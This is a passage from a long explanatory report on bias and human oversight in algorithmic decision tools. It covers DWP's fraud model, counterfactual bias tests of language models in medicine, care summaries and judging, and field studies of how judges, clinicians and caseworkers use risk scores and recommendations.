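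To compare its model with random selection, DWP used a control sample that it describes as random high-risk and random low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high-risk, the model could not outperform it by more than a factor of two, so the reported ratio of 2.9 makes sense only if DWP sampled both groups at the same rate or reweighted the results.

The largest gap is that DWP analysed only age, one of the nine characteristics that the Equality Act protects. It could not test the others because it requires at least 70% of claimants to have answered its optional equality questions, and too few of those referred had done so. According to Civil Service World, Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP's caution about limited data is reasonable, but claimants facing a check of their identity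 and housing have little reason to volunteer their ethnicity, so the data will not improve on their own.

Outside bodies have reached different conclusions. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* cites evidence that the model discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The 2025 figures are consistent with this for age and nationality, but they show fewer referrals for people who reported an illness, although reporting an illness is not the same as being legally disabled.

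The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, decided in August 2026 to take no action. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says that classified material from DWP satisfied it that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". Outsiders cannot check that material. Even if the statement is true, it does not account for the ratio of 2.27, just as leaving race out of the American health score did not prevent racial disparities.

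### Choosing claims to review

The advances model deals only with new claimants. The newer model, which IBTimes UK reported was in a live test, helps select existing claims for a Targeted Case Review. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes this as a check that a claimant is getting the right amount, which can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. Even when staff make the decisions, a claimant whose claim is selected still bears the burden of the review.

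MPs have found it hard to get figures. In July 2025 an MP asked whether DWP collects data on errors and false positives from "algorithmic fraud detection tools". DWP replied that it does not use that term, and that the advances model was the only machine learning model in live service at scale (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). In October 2026 another MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and the rates for each protected characteristic. DWP answered that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

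The answer can be literally true, since an employee decides whether to pay the requests that the advances model sends them, and a case review is formally a check of accuracy. But the MP wanted to know whom the software singles out and how often it is right, and the published fairness analysis shows that DWP can calculate at least part of this. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), addressed to the Public Accounts Committee and dated 10 July 2026, concerns an assessment of the advances model's effectiveness. Effectiveness is a different question from the MP's, because a model can catch more fraud overall while its mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

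### People and decisions outside the data

Even a careful audit covers only recorded outcomes. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, reports that DWP's random referrals give it some idea of the fraud its model misses, but that it has no formal programme of random checks to measure how much fraud there is among advances. DWP's estimate of that fraud for 2024 to 2025 ranges from £0 to £60 million, which is too wide to calculate a reliable false negative rate.

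These audits omit people whom the system never scored. The hospital study covered patients enrolled in particular insurance contracts, so it excluded uninsured people. The kidney correction helped Black candidates who were already on the waiting list. A patient whose doctor did not refer her because of an inflated estimate of kidney function had no waiting time to backdate and is not among the 14,300.

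Most audits also examine only the score, not the decisions made with it. ProPublica counted 805 Black defendants with a medium or high score and no new arrest, but its comparison does not show how many of them a judge jailed because of the score. The gap in error rates did little harm if judges ignored the scores, but more harm than the table suggests if they followed high scores for Black defendants and disregarded them for white defendants. Obermeyer and colleagues did examine decisions, and found that doctors at the hospital, who could enrol patients using their own judgment, made up for only a small part of the score's bias, much less than a better target variable would have.

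## Experiments on language models given the same case with different details

Researchers can test a language model much as the journalists tested Rotterdam's fraud model, by changing one detail of a case and seeing whether the answer changes. Because a language model accepts free text, that detail can be anything a case file might contain, such as a patient's race or a defendant's way of speaking.

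### What the method isolates

One case in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a 38-year-old who has had sudden pain in the left side for three hours, has vomited twice and cannot sit still. The model has to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and choose a type of painkiller. The patient is a white man in one version and a Black woman in another, and every other word is the same. If the answers differ consistently over many runs, the patient's identity must be the cause.

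Researchers need many runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In this study, Mistral's Ministral 3 gave different decisions about strong opioids in 17% of pairs of runs on an identical prompt, a rate researchers call the noise floor. When the patient's identity differed between the two prompts, the rate was 19%. Without the noise floor for comparison, a reader could mistake ordinary randomness for bias.

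Results can also depend on how a case indicates someone's identity. A stated label such as "Black woman" may trigger caution that a model learned in training, while a name can also suggest age or class. When the case gave only a name, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Most of that gap came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker, and it almost disappeared with the other, Todd Walsh. The form of the question can matter too. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) varied only names in hiring, lending and triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups, but asking models to rank people instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did.

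These tests leave out much of real use. Most use short, tidy cases and allow only a brief answer, whereas a hospital's model may process years of notes, and a doctor may overrule it or accept its answer too readily. A model can also give different patients the same answer and be wrong. In the pain study, Meta's Llama 3.2 barely distinguished between patients, but it matched the clinician's reference answer only 5% of the time because it nearly always chose the high dose.

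### Emergency care and pain

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, reports one of the largest medical tests. In the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each written 32 ways with the same clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the number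 of comparisons.

With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so the sixfold difference is more informative than the significance tests. The models recommended urgent care more often for Black patients, which is unexpected because human doctors have tended to undertreat Black patients' pain. The extra recommendations could still harm these patients, since unnecessary procedures carry risks.

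Newer tests suggest that some of these effects have faded. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that judged changes in priority against what had happened to the patients. Homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes, but race, language and insurance did not. The audit gives more reason to worry about homelessness than about race, though it is not a strict replication of the work by Omar and colleagues because its cases and methods differ.

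The evidence on sex is harder to interpret because models also change their answers at random. In an earlier triage audit of five commercial models by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added demographic labels to medical exam questions, and 20.3% of answers changed. But in separate research on clinical decisions, six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their answers when the prompt stayed the same. Randomness could therefore explain the 20.3% rate, but probably not the 43.8% rate.

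Researchers found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain differently by race and sex, but this effect has largely disappeared in newer models. A later study of GPT-4 and Gemini did not find it. Young and Matthews then tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. None of their 1,386 comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in pain ratings in 237 of 238 comparisons.

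They were less certain about opioids. In nine of 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases, they could not rule out a gap of ten percentage points in how often models offered one. Six differences remained statistically significant after a weaker correction within single models, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, with its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men ten percentage points more often than to white men.

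The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Running one version of Gemma 3 through a different service raised its share from 6% to 31%. A hospital that tests one set-up therefore cannot assume the results apply to another. The commercial models in the study were cheaper ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the findings may not hold for the strongest models.

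### When patients should get different answers

Some differences between groups are medically justified. Pregnancy can explain abdominal pain in a young woman but not in a man, so a model that ignored sex could miss an emergency. One of Young and Matthews's cases involved sickle cell disease, which is more common among Black Americans, so they repeated the analysis without that case and reached the same conclusions.

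A detail about a patient should affect a model's recommendation only if it changes what a doctor should do, given everything else in the file. Homelessness can be a good reason to keep someone with an infected wound in hospital, because they may have nowhere clean to recover, but it is a poor reason to make them wait longer. Income does not affect how useful a scan is for diagnosis. If a patient cannot afford a scan, the doctor still needs to know that it is medically advisable before discussing the cost. Higher rates of depression in a group might justify asking a member about their mood, but not referring someone with a broken wrist for a psychiatric assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences Omar and colleagues found.

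The law also allows some differences in treatment. English courts consider income when setting fines, so a poorer offender should pay less for the same offence, but race cannot justify a heavier sentence.

Researchers therefore need to know the right answer for each version of a case, which can be difficult in medicine. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), experts agreed with 92% of the intended answers for lending but only 67% for triage. The clinician who reviewed the triage cases objected that triage means ranking patients by priority, whereas the test required a yes-or-no answer.

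### Summaries of care records

A model can influence a decision without recommending anything, because a social worker may rely on its summary of a long file. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries using real records of 617 older people from a London council. He left out records in which swapping the person's gender would change the meaning, such as those mentioning domestic violence. He then made a male and a female version of each record used, and a program checked that the two versions had matching sentences and word counts. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

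Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma did. The table counts words in Gemma's summaries.

| Word or theme | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The overall differences are modest, at 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. The gap for "disabled" is large, but the word appeared only 19 times in about 7,400 summaries. Omissions could still matter in individual cases. One summary said a man had gone to hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "health complications". Rickman searched for invented diagnoses and found only 18 across all four models, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out.

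The study did not test whether social workers would give women less care after reading these summaries. It used small models from 2024, and the two main ones gave different results, so it cannot show whether current models have the same fault. The newer Gemma 3 did not disadvantage women in the pain study, but rating pain is a different task from leaving details out of a summary.

Models struggle to identify what matters in a case file even when the client's identity stays the same. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency in which models could help caseworkers trace themes through a family's case, but could not reliably identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases.

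### Dialect and criminal judgments

Someone who never states their race may reveal it by how they write or speak. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared how language models responded to texts in African American English and to equivalents in standard American English. When the models had to judge a hypothetical defendant from such a text, they were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death.

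The models often described African Americans favourably when the researchers mentioned race openly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. An auditor who varied only racial labels could have missed the problem.

Dialect still affects how newer models judge people. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on 35 pairs of short texts with the same content. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered yes when the text was in African American English, in percentage points averaged across the models.

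| Question about the text or writer | Difference |
|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | −77 |
| Educated? | −69 |
| Worth hiring? | −31 |
| Intelligent? | −18 |
| Angry? | +15 |
| Toxic? | +9 |

The gap in the first row partly reflects convention, since many readers would call standard English more professional. Convention does not justify the gaps in intelligence or anger, because the two texts in each pair have the same content.

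Names had a much weaker effect than dialect, and in hiring the effect was reversed. Models rated people with typically Black names as worth hiring about three percentage points more often than people with typically white names. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors test most often while leaving dialect largely alone. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test how the companies trained their models.

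Törnberg's models did not decide verdicts or sentences, so his results do not show whether current models would repeat the older criminal judgments. But they give courts a reason to test models on real speech before using them to summarise interviews or letters from defendants. Using models to rank people could increase the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found stronger stereotypes when a model was given both dialects together. Extra training reduced the average gap when models judged one text at a time, but not consistently in direct comparisons.

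### Precedent against sympathy

Few experiments compare a model with real judges on the same case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes committed by an army he supported. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

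The researchers varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the general was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. His attitude was meant to be legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

| Precedent | Defendant | GPT-4o upheld | Judges upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% |
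| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% |
| Supports reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% |
| Supports reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% |

A precedent for reversal lowered GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions by 22 percentage points on average. Making the defendant unsympathetic lowered it by six points, which could be due to chance. Sympathy for the defendant strongly influenced judges when precedent supported conviction, but the judges showed no significant tendency to follow precedent. Ninety-one law students had decided the same appeal much as the model did.

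The comparison has weaknesses. Only about eight judges saw each version, and 25 runs of one model are not equivalent to 25 independent judges. GPT-4o read summaries of the longest documents because the originals were too long for it. The sympathetic general was a Croat and the other a Serb, so the two differed in ethnicity as well as attitude. GPT-4o also upheld 76% of convictions when precedent supported reversal, so it did not follow precedent strictly.

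The newer GPT-5 followed the law more strictly. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave it the full documents from a car accident dispute that other researchers had put to 61 federal judges. The court had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped part of the victim's damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap and would allow her $750,000. Half the cases were set in Wyoming, where a fixed rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The rest were set in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived.

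GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Sympathy for either person had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. But judges did seem to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%.

Neither experiment shows that models ignore every irrelevant detail. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, and found an elevated tendency to see victims as more virtuous because someone had wronged them. The results also varied between models and between runs. *Silicon Formalism* cites research in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of a set of legal questions, even with randomness set to its minimum.

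### Is the stricter judge the better one?

If a judge's job is to apply settled law, GPT-5 did it better than the judges. People can plan around rules that courts apply predictably, and a defendant's sentence should not depend on whether a judge likes him. Sympathy appears to have affected the judges' decisions in the war crimes appeal, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons, which makes it hard for a lawyer to challenge on appeal.

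Legal realists believe that judges do and sometimes should consider more than formal rules. On this view, a judge who avoided the cap in the car accident case may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of the money a court had found she was owed. Posner and Saran point out that such departures from the rules can help the law develop and keep public support, so a strictly formal model could endanger the rule of law.

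However, judges can challenge an unjust rule openly. Fourteen US state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages, giving reasons that lawyers and legislators could examine. A judge who quietly applies the wrong state's law helps one victim but leaves the cap in place for the next. The war crimes results are even harder to defend as a pursuit of justice, because judges upheld the conviction more often when precedent supported reversal (86%) than when it supported conviction (65%). With so few judges, this difference may be due to chance.

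Applying rules strictly is a fault when the law requires judgment. A general's remorse may be irrelevant to whether he aided a crime, but courts often consider it when sentencing him. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, and its tendency to follow precedent disappeared. Telling a model to be merciful may therefore fail and may change its decisions in other ways.

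South Dakota's test also leaves room for discretion. Posner and Saran are unsure that it always requires the law of the state where both people live, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable readings of the test. GPT-5 chose that state's law every time, in effect turning a flexible standard into a fixed rule. A state might prefer a fixed rule, but its legislature or supreme court should make that choice.

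## Experiments with judges, clinicians and caseworkers

In most courts, hospitals and child welfare agencies, a person still makes the final decision, so a system's effect depends on what people do with its advice. Comparing offices that use a score with offices that don't is a poor way to measure that effect, because a county that buys a risk score may also have appointed new judges or changed its bail policy in the same year.

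A randomised trial avoids the problem by randomly choosing which cases come with advice. With enough cases, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a large difference in results must come from the advice. In a natural experiment, a law, a cut-off or an accident divides the cases instead. Natural experiments often cover many real decisions, but researchers have to show that the groups did not otherwise differ.

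### A trial in Dane County

At a first court hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge can release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial there of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In a random half of cases, the judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers also calculated the recommendation for the other half, but the judge did not see it. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

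| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 21% | 17% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9% | 7% |

Seeing the recommendation led the judge to make a matching decision in about one more case in every 18, but it barely changed how often the judge set cash bail.

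The researchers wanted to know whether the decisions improved, but nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. In the first half, 620 people receive signature bonds and behave well, compared with 600 in the second. Random assignment should have put about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond in each half, so the judge must have set cash bail for about 20 fewer of them in the first. The researchers can work this out without knowing how many such people there were in total.

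The PSA made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong, whether the outcome measured was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge also did not get better at recognising when to reject a recommendation of cash bail.

The court never let the PSA decide alone and some outcomes could not be observed, so the researchers calculated the range of results the PSA could have produced. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and following it every time would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge set, especially for non-white defendants. Whether that is worse overall depends on how each kind of error is weighted. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better if one needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, the judge did better even if a needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a violent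 crime. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any of them.

These results may be compatible with the New York study, in which a model ranked defendants better than judges did. That study compared the model with judges at the same release rate, while the PSA recommended cash bail much more often than the Dane County judge set it. The PSA's recommendation also depends on a separate formula that reflects the county's resources and tolerance for risk. Dane County could make that formula more lenient without changing the scores, so the trial is stronger evidence against the recommendations than against the scores.

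The trial may also understate the PSA's effect, because a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases could learn to anticipate it in the rest. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to the language model Llama 3, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is an old model and saw only a short list of facts, so this result is weak evidence of what current models would do with a full case file.

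### Kentucky: who gets the blame

Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976. Camner McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a version from March 2011 with 12 questions and up to 24 points, including seven for a new charge while another case was pending. Judges saw only whether a defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Courts usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, but here the score stayed the same, so researchers could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

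Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it. In a longer version of the study, Albright reports that people just below the cut-off were already about 6 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law required judges to look at risk levels, and about 14 points more likely afterwards. The 8-point increase is large, since only 16% of people who scored 14 avoided money bail. After allowing for the possibility that some judges may have ignored risk levels before the law, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made no-money bail 30–40% more common for people near the cut-off.

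Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because the legislature shares the blame for a release it recommended. In 2018, a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay, and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody will ever know whether he would have come to court if released, but if the judge had released him and he had committed a crime, her mistake would have been public.

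The best evidence for this explanation comes from people charged with minor offences who had no points for their record. Judges already knew that these defendants were low risk, so better prediction cannot explain why the share who avoided money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. However, judges who were not worried about blame could also have caused the rise by deferring to the legislature.

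Research quoted by Narayanan found that Kentucky's law also widened a racial gap. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed it every time, the gap across all defendants would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

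Few judges seem to have treated their own Black and white defendants differently in response to the law. About three quarters of the difference disappears once Albright accounts for which judge heard each case, because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation overall. Those judges may have expected less protection from political criticism if they were lenient. But the link between judges' share of Black defendants and their response is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for which counties are rural, so something else about cities could be responsible.

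Judges generally followed the recommendation far less than legislators might have hoped. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only 4. No-money bail rose more, presumably because some of the defendants who received it would otherwise have paid their bail. The society blames the low compliance on the political pressure created by Kentucky's judicial elections.

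### Virginia: young and high-risk

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison. If someone scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing form recommended an alternative punishment.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the form's recommendation influenced sentencing. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed or imprisoned than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one.

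Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's overall effect by comparing changes in sentencing for eligible offenders with changes for offenders the score did not cover. Judges had moved jail time from low scorers to high scorers without reducing the total. Reoffending should have fallen if the score had helped judges identify the most dangerous people, but there was no robust evidence of a fall. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

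Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the risk score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. Virginia's judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. The table shows how the score changed sentences for young defendants compared with older ones, and the simulated effect if judges had always followed the recommendations.

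| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Judges' actual decisions | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

An audit that counted only reoffending would treat this leniency as a mistake. But a judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may know the risk and think jail would be wrong. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that studies such as the New York one may therefore have overestimated how badly judges predict. This objection is weaker for bail decisions, which are legally based on future conduct instead of blame, although judges may be reluctant to jail teenagers there too.

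A single score can also hide the conflict from the judge. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) reports a survey in which 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their risk tool, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who does not know that youth adds points may think a high score reflects a bad record. She would then punish a young defendant more harshly because of his age, while believing she was making allowances for it.

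Judges' use of discretion was sometimes harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. But the racial gap grew in the courts that relied on the score most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants with the same score.

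Other explanations for why reoffending did not fall are less convincing or only partial. Prison could have made people more likely to offend afterwards, cancelling out the benefit of locking up the riskiest, but the researchers found no sign of this over seven years. Reoffending is also hard to predict, and even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

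Virginia also used a score for sex offenders that was meant to lengthen sentences and could only authorise longer ones, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, much as the recommendation may have done in Kentucky. They offer this as a hypothesis, since judges may instead have concluded from the score that some offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

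The results in these three places are typical of the wider research. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews studies of AI in courts and concludes that such tools have changed bail and sentencing outcomes only slightly, if at all.

### Doctors given bad advice

Judges in these studies often rejected a score. Medical researchers have worried more about the opposite fault, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust automated advice too much. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested for it in a 2023 *JAMA* trial. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

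The participants saw predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. Half also saw explanations, which were heatmaps showing the parts of a chest X-ray the model had relied on. The changes below are relative to a baseline accuracy of about 73%, as reported in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023).

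| Advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |

Bad advice worsened diagnoses about four times as much as good advice without an explanation improved them. A hospital whose model is biased for one patient in four could therefore make worse diagnoses overall than it would without the model, even though the model is right about most patients.

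The heatmaps did not fix the problem. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but a doctor still has to judge whether those parts should matter. Jabbour notes that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate, which is hard to do while also making a diagnosis.

Other research gives little reason to expect more from this kind of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. With a visual explanation as well, it was 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In another experiment, with 118 non-experts, one style of explanation increased trust and satisfaction more than others. Greater trust is dangerous if the advice is wrong, so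 a hospital should not treat doctors' approval of an explanation as evidence that it works. The evidence is also weak, because the reviewers rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Stanford HAI describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases based on real patients. Those who could consult GPT-4, a language model, had a median score of 76, compared with 74 for those using ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored about 92.

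The two trials are consistent, because people who have difficulty telling good advice from bad will follow some bad advice and ignore some good advice. The trials also presented advice differently. Jabbour's participants saw a prediction about the patient, while the physicians with GPT-4 had to decide what to ask it and how to use the answer. Both trials used written cases. A doctor on a ward could order another test or ask a colleague, but would have less time and more patients, so it is unclear whether automation bias is weaker or stronger in practice.

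### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

Caseworkers have sometimes been better than the clinicians in Jabbour's study at spotting bad advice. In Allegheny County, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. They hear the caller's account and can look up hundreds of facts about the family in public records, which the county's tool condenses into a risk score. Workers can reject the score, but the county strongly encourages them to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

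For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs about families' past contact with child welfare services, so it showed workers incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this as a natural experiment to study how workers respond to errors. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers used other information to depart from wrong scores, including by investigating some reports with low scores when their experience or the records gave them reason for concern.

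The workers could catch mistakes more easily than the clinicians because the correct history was still in the county's records. A worker who looked it up could see that a family had been through the system before, whereas a doctor given a biased reading of an X-ray has no correct version to compare it with. If an agency showed its staff only the score, they would lose the information that let the workers catch the mistakes.

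A study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, described in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. In Kentucky, by contrast, following every recommendation would have produced a smaller racial gap than the judges' decisions did.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment at another US child welfare agency, in which access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Without a benchmark, workers may have relied partly on stereotypes. A low score may have prompted them to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead. Investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, so sparing low-risk families is a benefit. The researchers caution that the workers they spoke to were culturally sensitive and wanted greater equality,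 and that the result may not hold elsewhere.

The Allegheny tool remains controversial. Critics argue that its scores reflect agencies' excessive scrutiny of some families. The county can answer that it took unusual care. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that researchers Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill analysed the tool's ethics before its launch and that independent researchers evaluated its impact afterwards. It also cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools. Supporters argue that a worker with a few minutes to review hundreds of facts will miss things that matter to a child's safety.

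An ethical analysis before launch is a good precaution, but it cannot show how a tool will affect families. The overrides are a stronger defence of the county's practice, but they reflect poorly on the tool. If outcomes are fairer because workers reject some of the tool's scores, the workers deserve the credit, and the county weakens that protection whenever it presses them to follow a high score.

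### What an override can mean

Officials who override a score can correct its errors, take account of a human value it leaves out, or bring back their own bias. Suppose three judges see identical groups of 200 defendants. Every defendant has an estimated 50% risk of rearrest, and the recommendation based on the score is jail for all of them. Each judge releases 60 anyway.

| Judge | People released | Later rearrested |
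|---|---|---|
| A | Those with relatives who promise to help them | 12 of 60 |
| B | Those under 23 | 30 of 60 |
| C | White defendants | 30 of 60 |

If the court monitors only how often judges depart from the score, all three will look the same. Rearrest figures would show that judge A knew something the score didn't take into account. But they cannot distinguish judge B, who thinks young people deserve a second chance, from judge C, who favours white people. To tell B and C apart, the court has to know whom each judge released and decide which reasons for leniency are legitimate.

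Real officials are harder to classify, because one person can do all three. Virginia's judges were more lenient towards young defendants, and some also favoured white defendants. Allowing overrides without explanation would have let both practices continue, while forbidding overrides would have ended both but sent many more young people to jail.

Requiring reasons helps only if the requirement covers the decisions that matter. Virginia's judges had to justify a sentence in writing if it fell outside the official guidelines. But when a defendant's risk score led to a recommendation for an alternative to jail, both the alternative and the usual sentence counted as within the guidelines. A judge could therefore jail a low-risk defendant without explaining why, so the state's sentencing forms would not show whether the judge doubted the score, thought the crime deserved jail, or was harsher because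 of the defendant's race.

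## Official inquiries and court records: benefits and home care

A Virginia judge can ignore a risk score they distrust, but in the failures described here, agencies had either removed the staff who might have overruled the software or given them little discretion to do so. Inquiries and lawsuits later forced these agencies to hand over emails and legal advice and to give sworn testimony, so the records can show what officials knew as well as what the systems did.

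### Robodebt: how averaging creates a debt

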